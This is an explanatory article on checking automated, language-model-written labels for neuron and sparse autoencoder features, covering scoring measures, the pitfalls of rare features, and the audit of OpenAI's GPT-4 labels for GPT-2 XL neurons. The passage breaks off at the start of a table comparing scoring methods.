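# Checking automated labels of model features against ground truth

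## Model features, their labels and what a label can be checked against

A large language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every layer it computes a list of a few thousand numbers for each token, called the token's activation vector. Training adjusts the model until it predicts the next token well, but nobody assigns the numbers a meaning, so researchers have to work out afterwards what they represent. Researchers in this field, mechanistic interpretability, often split the activation vector into smaller units called features and give each one a label, a short plain-language statement of what the feature responds to or does. Language models now write most of these labels, because there are far too many for people to write, and other language models grade them. How informative a grade is depends on what the grader compares the label with.

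### From neurons to sparse features

A label can describe a single neuron, one of the intermediate numbers that a layer computes. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) counts a neuron as active on an input when its value there is positive. Most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things. No short label fits a neuron that fires on both legal clauses and references to the 1980s, for example. The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis, which *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) summarises as the claim that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, provided each feature is rarely active. On that view, the meaningful units are directions in the space of activation vectors, each a particular mixture of neurons,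 which researchers have to find.

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the most popular tool for the search. It is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few features drawn from a large set. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, write it in two steps, an encoder and a decoder:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

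Here $x$ is the activation vector for one token. The encoder takes one weighted sum of $x$ for every feature, adds an offset, and applies a function $\sigma$ that sets negative or small results to zero. Whatever survives is the feature's activation at that token. The decoder holds one direction per feature and adds these directions up, each multiplied by its feature's activation, to produce $\hat{x}$, an approximate copy of $x$. Training minimises

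$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f(x)\|_0$$

where the first term measures the copying error, the second counts the features that are not zero, and $\lambda$ sets how much error the SAE will tolerate for the sake of using fewer features. Designs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. Early SAEs penalised the sum of the activations, TopK SAEs keep only the $k$ largest, and JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each feature. The SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 have between about 16,000 and a million features, and their designers aimed for somewhere between 10 and 150 of them to be active on a given token.

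The loss rewards faithful copying and sparsity but doesn't measure meaning, so the expectation that sparse directions will also be nameable is an empirical assumption. It has held often enough to make SAEs standard, but unevenly. For instance, a larger SAE may split one concept across several narrower features. The copy also loses information. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which inserting an SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4 degraded its predictions to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computation. Even a perfect set of labels for that SAE would describe only the part of GPT-4 that the SAE had captured.

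### Writing labels by the million

At five minutes per feature, a person would need about eight months of full-time work to label an SAE with 16,384 features, and more than forty years to label one with a million. Each estimate is for one SAE at one place in one model. Google trained SAEs at three places in every layer of five Gemma 3 models. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a release for Alibaba's Qwen models, includes SAEs with about 80,000 features on each of the 64 layers of a single model, or more than five million features at one sparsity setting.

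Most projects therefore follow some version of the procedure described in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025). They first run the model over a large body of text and record where each feature fires and how strongly. A second language model, the labeller, then receives a selection of passages that activate the feature, with the activating tokens marked, and writes a label. In one of the paper's examples, the passages contained phrases such as "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat", and the labeller wrote a long sentence about words for directional movement or change, often a return or reversal. Another model, the scorer, receives the label and other passages and predicts how the feature behaves on them. It may predict the activation on every token (simulation), whether a passage activates the feature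 at all (detection), or whether the tokens marked in a passage are the ones that activate the feature (fuzzing). The score measures how well these predictions match the recorded activations.

Labels have to be tested on passages the labeller has not seen, because otherwise a label that merely lists what the passages contain will score well. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) drew its labelling and test passages from separate sets of articles, about 500,000 tokens each. The labeller saw up to ten of a feature's strongest examples and five from each quarter of the feature's activation range. The test used up to 50 activating passages and 50 random inactive ones, plus up to 50 harder ones in which the feature was inactive but a feature with a similar decoder direction was active. Two language models from different companies each wrote labels and tested the other's.

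Many of the resulting labels appear on Neuronpedia, an open-source website that Johnny Lin created, where anyone can look up a feature, read its label, see the text that activates it and try new text. It offers search over 50 million features and other vectors, and Neuronpedia's *Introduction* lists a further 8.6 million neurons from ten models. The site began as a game in which people wrote the labels. According to Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*, the game collected over 10,000 labels, and half scored higher than GPT-4's. Lin's team closed the game in early 2024 to focus on tools for researchers. People could evidently match GPT-4 on quality, but 10,000 labels are too few to cover even one small SAE.

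### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

A label produced by this loop is a hypothesis. Sharkey and colleagues complain that their field has regularly mistaken such hypotheses for conclusions. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) grade the evidence for labels in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. They consider support weak if a label rests only on selected activating examples, and moderate if it predicts activations on unseen positive and negative passages. For stronger support, they require counterexamples and a demonstration that the label distinguishes its feature from similar ones.

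A label can be too broad, covering a lot of text that doesn't activate the feature, or too narrow, missing text that does. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples of overly broad labels from Neuronpedia. One feature was labelled roughly "web development instructions", but passages that a model wrote to fit that label did not activate it at all. Another was labelled "third-person singular verbs", but it actually activated on the word "Hates" in film titles. Labels tend to be too narrow when the labeller is given only a feature's strongest activations. Paulo and colleagues found that such labels were concise and specific but missed much of the text that activated the feature more weakly, while sampling across the whole activation range could make the labels vague. An accurate label can also fail to distinguish its feature from others. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*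 (2026) reports one set of annotations in which 101 features share the label "plural nouns".

To measure these errors, a tester sorts the passages into four groups. A true positive (TP) activates the feature and the scorer, going by the label, accepts it. A false positive (FP) does not activate the feature but the scorer accepts it anyway. A false negative (FN) activates the feature and the scorer rejects it, and a true negative (TN) is a correct rejection. The standard measures follow:

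- Precision, TP / (TP + FP), is the share of accepted passages that really activate the feature. It falls when a label is too broad.
- Recall, TP / (TP + FN), is the share of activating passages that the scorer accepts. It falls when a label is too narrow.
- F1, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), is the harmonic mean of the two and is high only when both are.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of non-activating passages that the scorer rejects, TN / (TN + FP).
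- AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) applies when the scorer gives a degree of confidence. It is the probability that a random activating passage gets a higher confidence than a random non-activating one, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.5.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates the first two definitions with six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that fires on pets. The last two columns below apply the other definitions to the same pictures.

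| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| cat | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| pet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| animal | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Precision alone cannot tell "pet" from "dog", and recall alone cannot tell "pet" from "animal".

### Why rare features make a label look better than it is

The neuron in the pets example fires on half the pictures, whereas Paulo and colleagues estimate that a typical SAE feature activates on less than 0.01% of passages. This difference in frequency greatly affects precision.

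Suppose that a scorer using some label accepts 90% of the passages that activate a feature and 5% of those that do not. A test with 1,000 passages of each kind yields 900 true positives and 50 false positives, so precision is 900/950, or about 0.95. Now let the same scorer loose on a million ordinary passages, of which one in a thousand activates the feature. It accepts 900 of the 1,000 activating passages, and also 49,950 of the 999,000 others. Precision is 900/50,850, about 0.02. The general formula, which *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives for rare events of any kind, is

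$$\text{Precision} = \frac{pr}{pr + (1-p)\,q}$$

with $p$ the share of passages that activate the feature, $r$ the share of those that the scorer accepts (recall again) and $q$ the share of the others that it accepts. To bring precision up to even one half in the example, the scorer would have to accept fewer than one in a thousand non-activating passages.

F1 drops along with precision, from 0.92 to about 0.03. Balanced accuracy stays at 0.925 in both settings because it doesn't depend on how common each kind of passage is, and neither does AUROC. Plain accuracy is worse still, because a scorer that rejected everything would be right 99.9% of the time. Oikarinen and colleagues tested the measures by taking a correct set of concept labels, adding as many wrong positives as there were right ones, and checking whether the score dropped. For a feature that fires once in a thousand passages,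 that change halves precision but lowers balanced accuracy only from 1 to 0.9995. F1 and correlation passed the test, but balanced accuracy and AUROC failed.

F1, however, depends on the mix of passages in the test. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, adopted it because features are inactive most of the time, but they computed it on 50 activating and 50 non-activating passages per feature, as if the feature fired half the time. One of their features, from a close relative of the SAE, got a perfect score with a label about the verb "search" and its variants. Yet the passages they print for it include a list of book titles containing a "Search" on which the feature did not fire. A perfect score is not surprising with only 50 random non-activating passages, since a scorer that wrongly accepts 5% of such passages will still judge all 50 correctly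 about one time in thirteen.

A balanced test is a reasonable way to compare labels with each other. Most readers of a label will assume that text matching it is likely to activate the feature, but a balanced test provides little evidence about whether this is true.

### What can serve as the reference

All of these measures need something to count as the right answer. In large-scale work that is nearly always the recorded activations. These are exact, since running the same text through the same model and SAE gives the same numbers without relying on an annotator's opinion. But more than one description can fit the same activations. The strongest activations of the film-title feature fit "Hates in film titles" and "third-person singular verbs" equally well, because "hates" is such a verb. Only text that separates the two descriptions can decide between them, and whoever designs the test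 has to think of including it. The choice of corpus also matters. Sharkey and colleagues describe a study of BERT, an older language model, in which annotators gave the same directions very different meanings depending on which dataset the examples came from. A good score against recorded activations therefore shows only that the label predicts the feature on text like the test text.

Experimenters can also test labels on networks whose features are already known. They can write a small network's weights by hand, compile a simple program into a network, or use the final layer of an image classifier, where training ties each neuron to a named class. They can then count how often a labeller is wrong. Known features also make it possible to test the measures used to score labels. Oikarinen and colleagues scored every pairing of neuron and candidate concept in networks of this kind and asked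 how reliably each measure ranked the correct pairings first. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation reached 0.88, F1 0.81, AUROC 0.77 and plain accuracy 0.72. Nobody has the true list of features for a real language model, and an error rate from these test networks carries over only to the extent that the model's features resemble theirs. The resemblance may be poor, because the features in test networks are usually clean, single concepts.

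Human annotation can be used in two ways. In the first, people mark which passages contain a concept, without looking at the model, and a tester then checks whether a feature fires on those passages. This defines the concept independently of any labeller, but it doesn't show whether the model uses that concept or a close correlate. In the second, people read a feature's activating passages and write the "correct" label themselves. Oikarinen and colleagues distrust this second use because it assumes that one correct description exists, which is doubtful for a polysemantic neuron. The annotators also work from the same top examples as the labeller, so those examples can mislead both in the same way.

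A label can be right about what activates a feature but wrong about what the feature does to the model's output, or the reverse. A feature on Neuronpedia has the label "documentation links and related topics". The words it promotes most include "Introduction", "Concepts" and "Installation", but it suppresses "documentation". The label may well describe what activates the feature, but it would mislead someone trying to predict the feature's effects. To test effects, researchers raise or lower the feature's activation during a run (steering) and watch the output, which gives evidence of causation that recorded activations cannot. Inferring causation this way has limits. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that changed a model's answer through a route the model had not previously used, and they note that removing a feature may have no effect if another pathway carries the same information.

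The remaining check is agreement between judges, where two or more models or people label or grade the same feature and a researcher compares their answers. It is the easiest check to arrange when a feature seems to respond to something abstract and no dataset has ground-truth labels for it. If the judges disagree, at least one of them is wrong or the label is too vague to apply consistently. Agreement is harder to interpret because language models learn from much the same text and may well produce the same tidy, over-general descriptions, in which case they will agree on a wrong label as readily as on a right one. Feldhus and Kopf want a benchmark of model components with agreed "gold" descriptions, but someone would still have to test those descriptions against activations or effects, since agreement alone could not make them correct.

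## GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 neurons and the audit that followed

Most automated labelling of language-model features descends from a project that OpenAI published in May 2023. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 label every neuron in GPT-2 XL and then grade the labels. GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter OpenAI model from 2019, has 307,200 neurons, with 6,400 in each of its 48 layers. Later in 2023, in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), a group based mainly at Stanford, audited 300 of the labels with the best grades. They tested the labels on new sentences and checked whether neurons with a given label had the expected effects. The labels did much worse than their grades had suggested.

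### How the simulation score works

Bills and colleagues ran 64-token excerpts of GPT-2's training text through the model and recorded every neuron's activation at every token. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* puts the number of excerpts at 60,000; Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) had modified OpenAI's code to try other prompts. For each neuron, GPT-4 received the five excerpts containing its highest activations. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026), the code first set negative activations to zero, scaled the positive ones to run from 0 to 10 and reduced them to whole numbers. GPT-4 received the result as a list with one token and its number per line, and replied with a short label.

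GPT-4 then acted as the scorer. Given the label and a passage the labeller had not seen, it predicted an activation between 0 and 10 for each token. Bills and colleagues called this simulating the neuron. The prediction can be a fraction because the code averages the eleven possible answers, weighting each by the probability the scorer gives it. For example, if the scorer gives 0 and 10 a probability of 50% each, the predicted activation is 5.

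The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and the recorded activations:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_i - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat{a}_i - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

Here $a_i$ is the real activation at token $i$, $\hat{a}_i$ is the predicted one, the bars denote averages, and $i$ runs over the pooled tokens of all the test passages. The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations, and about 0 if the two are unrelated. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, notes that adding a constant to the predictions, or multiplying them by a positive constant, leaves $r$ unchanged, so the scorer has to get the pattern right but not the scale.

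Most neurons fire rarely, so a handful of random passages may contain no activations to correlate. Bills and colleagues did compute one version of the score on random passages only, but the version that Huang and colleagues later audited used five passages that strongly activate the neuron and five random ones. Each passage is 64 tokens long, so a label's score is computed from only 640 tokens.

Bills and colleagues also compared this score with a more expensive one based on effects. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of university class notes, give the formula for this ablation score:

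$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n = s(x)) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\right]}{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n = \mu) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\right]}$$

In this formula, $m(x)$ stands for GPT-2's next-token predictions on text $x$. The numerator measures how much those predictions change when the experimenter replaces the activations of neuron $n$ with the simulated ones, $s(x)$. The denominator measures how much they change when the experimenter instead holds the neuron at its mean activation, $\mu$. Both use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a kind of distance between probability distributions, averaged over tokens. A score of 1 means that the simulated activations leave GPT-2's predictions unchanged, and 0 means that they are no better a substitute for the neuron's real activations than its mean activation. Bills and colleagues found that correlation tracked the ablation score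 reasonably well, and that people tended to prefer labels with higher scores, so they mostly used correlation.

### Most labels scored poorly

In an announcement with the same title as the paper, OpenAI acknowledged that the "vast majority" of the labels scored poorly. Chen sampled 400 of the neurons and found an average score of 0.160. A rule that ignores the label and uses the order of the passages in each data file can score higher. Huang and colleagues counted about 1,700 neurons, roughly 0.6% of the total, with a score of at least 0.8. Lee and colleagues found that the thousand best neurons scored between 0.83 and 0.98 and came mostly from the first few layers. OpenAI described most of the well-explained neurons as not very interesting.

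Scores fell in deeper layers, and fell sharply when Bills and colleagues labelled neurons in larger models. More capable labellers improved scores only slowly, and OpenAI judged GPT-4's labels to be worse than human ones. The low scores were partly due to the neurons themselves. In layer 10, where the average neuron scored 0.147, Bills and colleagues searched for directions in activation space that GPT-4 could label well. They alternated between writing a label for a direction and adjusting the direction to raise its score, and reached an average of 0.718. The comparison favours the directions, because the search optimised the same score that was used to evaluate them. It still gave researchers some reason to think that mixtures of neurons would be easier to label than single ones, which is the idea behind SAEs.

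Bills and colleagues also wrote "neuron puzzles", handmade artificial activation patterns that fit a known description. Lee and colleagues gave 19 of them to GPT-4 and measured how similar its labels were to the true descriptions, using a model that turns sentences into vectors. With OpenAI's prompt, the average similarity was 0.856, where 1 means identical. This score is hard to interpret because labels that two different models wrote for the same randomly chosen neurons had an average similarity of 0.82, and most labels for random neurons are poor. Nineteen puzzles are also too few to estimate an error rate.

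OpenAI warned that even a high-scoring label might fail on unfamiliar kinds of text, because it only described a correlation. It also pointed out that a label describes the text a neuron responds to, but not the neuron's effect on the rest of the model. A neuron that fires on full stops could help the model predict a capital letter, for instance, or count sentences. Huang and colleagues tested the labels for both problems.

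### Testing 300 of the best labels

Huang and colleagues drew 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 that scored at least 0.8. They treated each label as a claim that the neuron fires on every string the label describes and on no others, counting any activation above zero as firing.

The auditors built two sets of sentences for each label. To find text that fits the label but does not activate the neuron, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit and write a sentence around each. One label covered words expressing appreciation, importance or overlooking, and its list included "grateful", "crucial" and "neglect". To find text that activates the neuron but does not fit the label, they searched a large corpus for strings on which the neuron fires, kept the surrounding sentence, and asked GPT-3.5 whether the string fitted the label. For labels about spelling, they used a small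 program instead, because GPT-3.5 receives text as tokens rather than individual letters. They checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95% valid, and removed the wrong and ambiguous ones.

Huang and colleagues used the recorded activations to determine whether the neuron fired, and GPT-3.5 and the human checkers to determine whether a string fitted the label. They started from text that fitted the label and counted how often the neuron fired, which is what someone relying on the label would want to know. This design avoids the problem that rare features cause for precision.

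The neurons fired on 64% of the strings that fitted their labels (precision 0.64), and half of the strings that made them fire fitted the label (recall 0.50). The mean F1 was 0.56. When Huang and colleagues paired the labels with random neurons, F1 was zero, so GPT-4's labels do contain information about their neurons. But these labels were from the top 0.6%, and on this evidence a reader who used one to predict that a neuron would fire would still be wrong about a third of the time.

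One neuron labelled "days of the week" also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed the word "on", and the days it missed were not preceded by "on". GPT-4 had presumably seen several excerpts like "on Wednesday" and taken the day, rather than the "on", to be the pattern. Another neuron, labelled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", fired about as strongly on "major", "drastic" and "enormous". Huang and colleagues read 100 labels whose neurons also fired on text outside the label, and found at least six in which the extra words were opposites of the labelled concept. In most of the others, the neuron also responded to an unrelated but coherent concept, as expected of a polysemantic neuron. Labels about the form of words had somewhat higher precision than the rest, at 0.78 against 0.62.

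Huang and colleagues also tested whether several neurons with similar labels predict a concept better than a single neuron does. They trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the neurons' activations plus an offset, to separate strings that fit a label from strings that do not. They then compared neurons chosen by label with neurons chosen at random.

| Neurons used | F1, random neurons | F1, neurons chosen by label |
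|---|---|---|
| 1, no probe | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 0.69 | 0.73 |

The advantage of choosing by label almost disappears with 16 neurons. Huang and colleagues suggest that by then they had sampled most of the relevant neurons. Traces of a concept may also be spread so widely that a trained probe can recover it from almost any 16 neurons.

Across the 300 labels, the correlation between F1 and the original simulation score was -0.1, so a higher score did not indicate a better label within this group. The score could still be useful over its full range, because all 300 neurons scored between 0.8 and 1, and a narrow range tends to hide a relationship. Huang and colleagues did not test low-scoring labels, which might well have done worse.

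Huang and colleagues also counted any positive activation as firing, which held the labels to a stricter standard than OpenAI had claimed they met. OpenAI said only that labels scoring 0.8 or more accounted for most of a neuron's top-activating behaviour, and the activations given to the labeller had been converted to whole numbers, which turned weak ones into zeros. A higher threshold for firing would probably have raised recall but could only have lowered precision, since fewer of the strings that fit a label would then have counted as activating the neuron.

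Weak activations are arguably worth including. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, switched off the neurons of an image classifier one at a time and measured how much its accuracy and loss changed on each image. The 15 images that activated a neuron most strongly accounted for 0.26% of its total effect, and the top 2% for about 10%. If language models are similar, a label that fits only the strongest activations leaves out most of a neuron's effect.

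### Why ten passages rarely expose a wrong label

To show how a label with poor precision can get a high simulation score, Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". If the test strings come from the label, half of them are "2001", the neuron does not fire on those, and precision is 0.5. In OpenAI's test, by contrast, the mistake can only show up if one of the ten passages happens to contain "2001". Five of the passages are there because they contain "2000", and the other five are random. If a share $p$ of all passages contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random ones does is

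$$1 - (1 - p)^5 \approx 5p$$

For a year that appears in one passage in a thousand, the estimated chance of catching the error is about 0.5%. In the other 99.5% of cases, the random passages don't reveal the error, and a scorer that follows the label can score a perfect 1. The real chance of catching it is somewhat higher, because a passage that mentions 2000 may well mention 2001 too.

Even when "2001" does turn up, it lowers the label's score surprisingly little. Suppose that "2000" occurs once in each of the five top passages, always with the same activation, and that the scorer predicts 10 for either year and 0 for everything else. One stray "2001" among the 640 tokens lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.91, a second lowers it to 0.84, and a third brings it below 0.8. On a large body of ordinary text in which the two years were equally common, the same label would score only about 0.71.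 The main fault is therefore the choice of passages. Correlation did well in the tests by Oikarinen and colleagues described earlier, but they list OpenAI's version separately, as correlation on top-and-random text.

The test is therefore lenient towards labels that are too broad. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, makes the same criticism, calling simulation "biased toward recall". Its example is a scorer that marks the word "stop" in every context and still gets a high correlation. A label of "stop" will score well for a neuron that fires only on phrases such as "don't stop" and "can't stop", as long as few of the test passages use the word in any other way. The OpenAI team knew about this problem. According to the paper's list of contributions, Leo Gao discovered the "don't stop" neuron and was the first to notice that the labels were too broad.

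### Swapping activations between prompts

A neuron can fire on years without affecting how the model uses them. To test whether the model uses a neuron's information, Huang and colleagues performed interchange interventions, in which they ran the model on two prompts and copied a neuron's activation from one run into the other.

They explain the idea with the prompt "The year after Y is", on the condition that the model reliably answers with Y+1. The experimenter first runs the model on a source prompt, "The year after 2000 is", and records the neuron's activation. Next comes a base prompt, "The year after 2023 is". The model processes it normally, except that the experimenter overwrites the neuron's activation with the recorded one. If the neuron carries the year that the model goes on to use, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001. In symbols, the label passes for a base prompt $b$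 and a source prompt $s$ if

$$\tau\big(M_{a \leftarrow z}(b)\big) = \tau\big(M(s)\big)$$

where $z$ is the activation of neuron $a$ on the source prompt, $M_{a \leftarrow z}(b)$ is the run on the base prompt with that value copied in, and $\tau$ extracts the relevant answer from a run. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of prompt pairs that pass.

For the actual experiments, Huang and colleagues chose six common concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations, which between them covered about 80,000 of GPT-4's labels. They set two tasks for each concept, such as converting miles to kilometres for numbers, or completing "The capital of Canada is" for locations. They first verified that GPT-2 XL gave the right answers on at least 30 different inputs, then made 256 pairs of prompts per task. Since one neuron among thousands might have no visible effect by itself, they swapped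 whole groups of neurons within a layer or across several consecutive layers. They picked the groups in three ways:

- by label, taking the neurons with the highest simulation scores for labels about the concept;
- at random;
- by correlation, taking neurons that were highly active on the tokens expressing the concept and less active on the other tokens in the test prompts.

On most tasks, neurons picked by their GPT-4 labels changed the answer about as often as random ones, so the labels would have been little help in choosing which neurons to edit. Neurons picked by correlation changed the answer far more often. Neurons with labels about numbers did better than random ones, but still much worse than those picked by correlation.

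The correlation method had an advantage because it used activations on the test prompts, whereas GPT-4 had written its labels from unrelated text. But it showed that there were relevant neurons to find. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the highest correlation accounted for 80% of the effect of swapping the entire layer. That is still more than a thousand neurons, and Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour. This is weaker evidence against the labels as descriptions of what activates a neuron than it may seem, because everything else in the network still reflects 2023 after the swap.

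The small influence of single neurons also helps reconcile the result with OpenAI's ablation score, which had seemed to support simulation. That score measures whether simulated activations can replace the real ones, relative to the neuron's own effect, however small. It doesn't test whether the neuron carries the labelled concept in a form the model uses to complete a task. Researchers later used steering to test the labels of SAE features.

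### What "related to" means

Some labels are hard to test because it is unclear exactly what they cover. Huang and colleagues give the example "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". If the neuron fires on a question mark, the label could be right, because a question mark ends a sentence, or wrong, because it isn't a period. Many of GPT-4's labels have this form, a general category followed by a narrower one, so readers can't tell whether the label covers the rest of the general category.

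The phrase "related to," which appears in more than 30% of OpenAI's labels, causes a similar problem. "Mentions of pizza and related food items" might cover pizza toppings, Italian food in general, or both. Testers have no one to ask what a label means, so their results depend partly on how they read it. Huang and colleagues removed ambiguous sentences from their own test, which was fair to GPT-4 but means their error rates apply only to the clearer cases.

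OpenAI's scoring could also hide ambiguity, because GPT-4 both wrote and interpreted the labels. If it habitually used "related to" in a particular way, it could predict the activations correctly from a label that would mislead a person. Oikarinen and Weng recommend using different models as labeller and scorer, because otherwise a shared misunderstanding, or even a private code, would get a high score. People preferred high-scoring labels, which is some evidence against a private code but is not much evidence of how people would interpret the vague ones.

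Huang and colleagues considered restricting labels to a more precise subset of English. They concluded that readers would then need training to understand the labels, which removes much of the appeal of English, and that an existing formal language, such as a programming language, might be better. A program either accepts a string or rejects it, so deciding whether a label applies to a string takes no judgement.

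Others have since tried versions of this. Zhang and Wang describe a 2024 OpenAI paper that replaced sentences with patterns of consecutive tokens, some of them wildcards. These patterns took less compute to produce and made precision and recall easy to measure, but they could express less. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) keeps the usual procedure, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as both labeller and scorer, but has the labeller write in a structured language. Exact patterns work best for features that respond to particular words or phrases. A program for a feature that responds to sarcasm would probably still need a vague concept and a model to judge it.

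### How far the audit reaches

Huang and colleagues tested only GPT-2 XL, which was already four years old at the time, and they caution against extending their results directly to models with new architectures. The data also contained a small error because OpenAI had run the GPT-2 models with a slightly different activation function from the original. OpenAI disclosed this in August 2023 in a notice added to its code repository, which the software index Ecosyste.ms reproduces. The error probably mattered little, since the median difference in activation was 0.009 in the smallest GPT-2 model.

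The choice of single neurons matters more, because any short label for a polysemantic neuron will have poor recall. Huang and colleagues inspected cases in which a neuron fired on text outside its label, and most were of this kind. A better labeller could do little about them except write longer labels, but it could improve precision. GPT-4 labelled the "days of the week" neuron from its five strongest excerpts, without seeing examples where a day was mentioned but the neuron did not fire. A better labeller, or GPT-4 with such counterexamples, could have noticed the role of "on". OpenAI reported that scores improved when GPT-4 proposed counterexamples and revised its labels after seeing the activations.

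Rewording the prompt made less difference. Lee and colleagues replaced the list of tokens and numbers with ordinary text followed by a list of the most active words. This clearly improved GPT-3.5's labels but made no significant difference to GPT-4's. They also rated labels by hand, looking at each neuron's activations on OpenAI's website, and gave GPT-4's labels an average of 4.4 out of 5. Those neurons only had to score above 0.35, while the neurons in the audit scored at least 0.8 and still had an F1 of 0.56. The hand ratings and the F1 measure different things, but the gap suggests that a label can look convincing beside a neuron's recorded activations and still fail on sentences written to test it.

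Later researchers kept OpenAI's basic procedure of writing a label, predicting activations from it and scoring the predictions. Johnny Lin adapted OpenAI's original labelling prompt for newer models, and Neuronpedia offers it as *oai_token-act-pair*. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) includes simulation on the 0-to-10 scale as one of its four scores. The biggest change was to label SAE features instead of neurons. For large runs, many also replaced simulation with detection and fuzzing, which need only one answer per passage, so the same budget covers far more passages.

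## Labelling sparse autoencoder features by the million

In July 2024 EleutherAI released open-source code that labels SAE features and grades the labels. It estimated that running the code on 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $1,300 with Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, compared with roughly $200,000 for earlier methods. Most of the saving came from replacing simulation with cheaper tests. The code became a library called Delphi, which Paulo and colleagues described in a paper that appeared in October 2024 and at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025.

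### Writing the label

Paulo and colleagues recorded feature activations on 10 million tokens of web text, in stretches of 256 tokens. About 15% of the features in a 131,000-feature SAE for Google's Gemma 2 9B never fired on this text, so a labeller would have had no examples of them firing.

For each remaining feature, Llama 3.1 70B received 40 excerpts of 32 tokens. Markers surrounded the activating words, and a list after each excerpt gave their activation strengths. The model's task was to write one short description of what the excerpts had in common, ignoring uninformative excerpts and not offering several alternatives. The prompt also included worked examples, such as excerpts with "over the moon" and "till the cows come home" marked, followed by a label about idioms with positive sentiment. Having the model reason step by step before labelling took much more computation and didn't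 clearly improve the labels. Because each excerpt had only 32 tokens, the labeller was likely to miss patterns that depend on longer passages. Paulo and colleagues left features that respond to such patterns for later work.

OpenAI had shown GPT-4 only the excerpts that activated a neuron most strongly. Paulo and colleagues compared this with two alternatives. In one, they drew excerpts at random from all those that activated the feature. In the other, they ranked those excerpts by activation strength, divided them into ten equal groups (deciles) and drew from each.

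### Four ways to grade a label

A feature might fire on the word "cold" when it means the illness but not when it means a low temperature, and the labeller might describe it as "the word 'cold', meaning an illness".

In detection, the scorer reads the label and five passages and answers 1 or 0 for each passage. It should answer 1 for "I caught a cold on the flight" and 0 for "the committee adjourned until Tuesday". It doesn't have to say which word activates the feature, so a vaguer label such as "people complaining about their health" would also score well.

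Fuzzing tests whether a label identifies the right words within a passage. The scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether those tokens fit the label. It should accept "I caught a cold on the flight" if "cold" is marked and reject it if "flight" is marked. The label about health complaints would help less here, because it gives the scorer little reason to prefer "cold" to "caught".

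Surprisal scoring asks no question at all. A language model reads the label followed by a passage, and the tester records how probable the model finds the passage. The tester then repeats this with a filler label, "Various unrelated sentences". The difference is the label's information value for that passage:

$$v(x) = \log p(x \mid z) - \log p(x \mid \tilde{z})$$

where $x$ is the passage, $z$ the real label and $\tilde{z}$ the filler. Suppose that the passage about the flight has a log probability of -31 after the filler and -27 after the real label, so its information value is 4. For the committee passage the numbers might be -29 and -30, which gives -1. The label's score is the AUROC of these values.

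Embedding scoring treats the label as a search query. A small model converts the label and each passage into vectors, and the tester measures the angle between the label's vector and each passage's vector. The passage about the flight should be closer to the label than the one about the committee. The score is again an AUROC. Paulo and colleagues used a model with 400 million parameters and found that one with 7 billion did not do significantly better.

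Delphi also has an intervention score, which grades a label against the feature's effects on the model's output.

### What the cheaper scores measure

The table gives the estimated cost of grading 100,000 features on 100 passages each, with Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer for every method except embedding. The other columns are rank correlations, which are 1 if two scores put the labels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Paulo and colleagues used 800 labels to compute the correlations with simulation. For the human ratings, people judged 81 labels on a four-point scale, checking each against at least five passages.

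| Score | Cost | Correlation with simulation | Correlation with human ratings |
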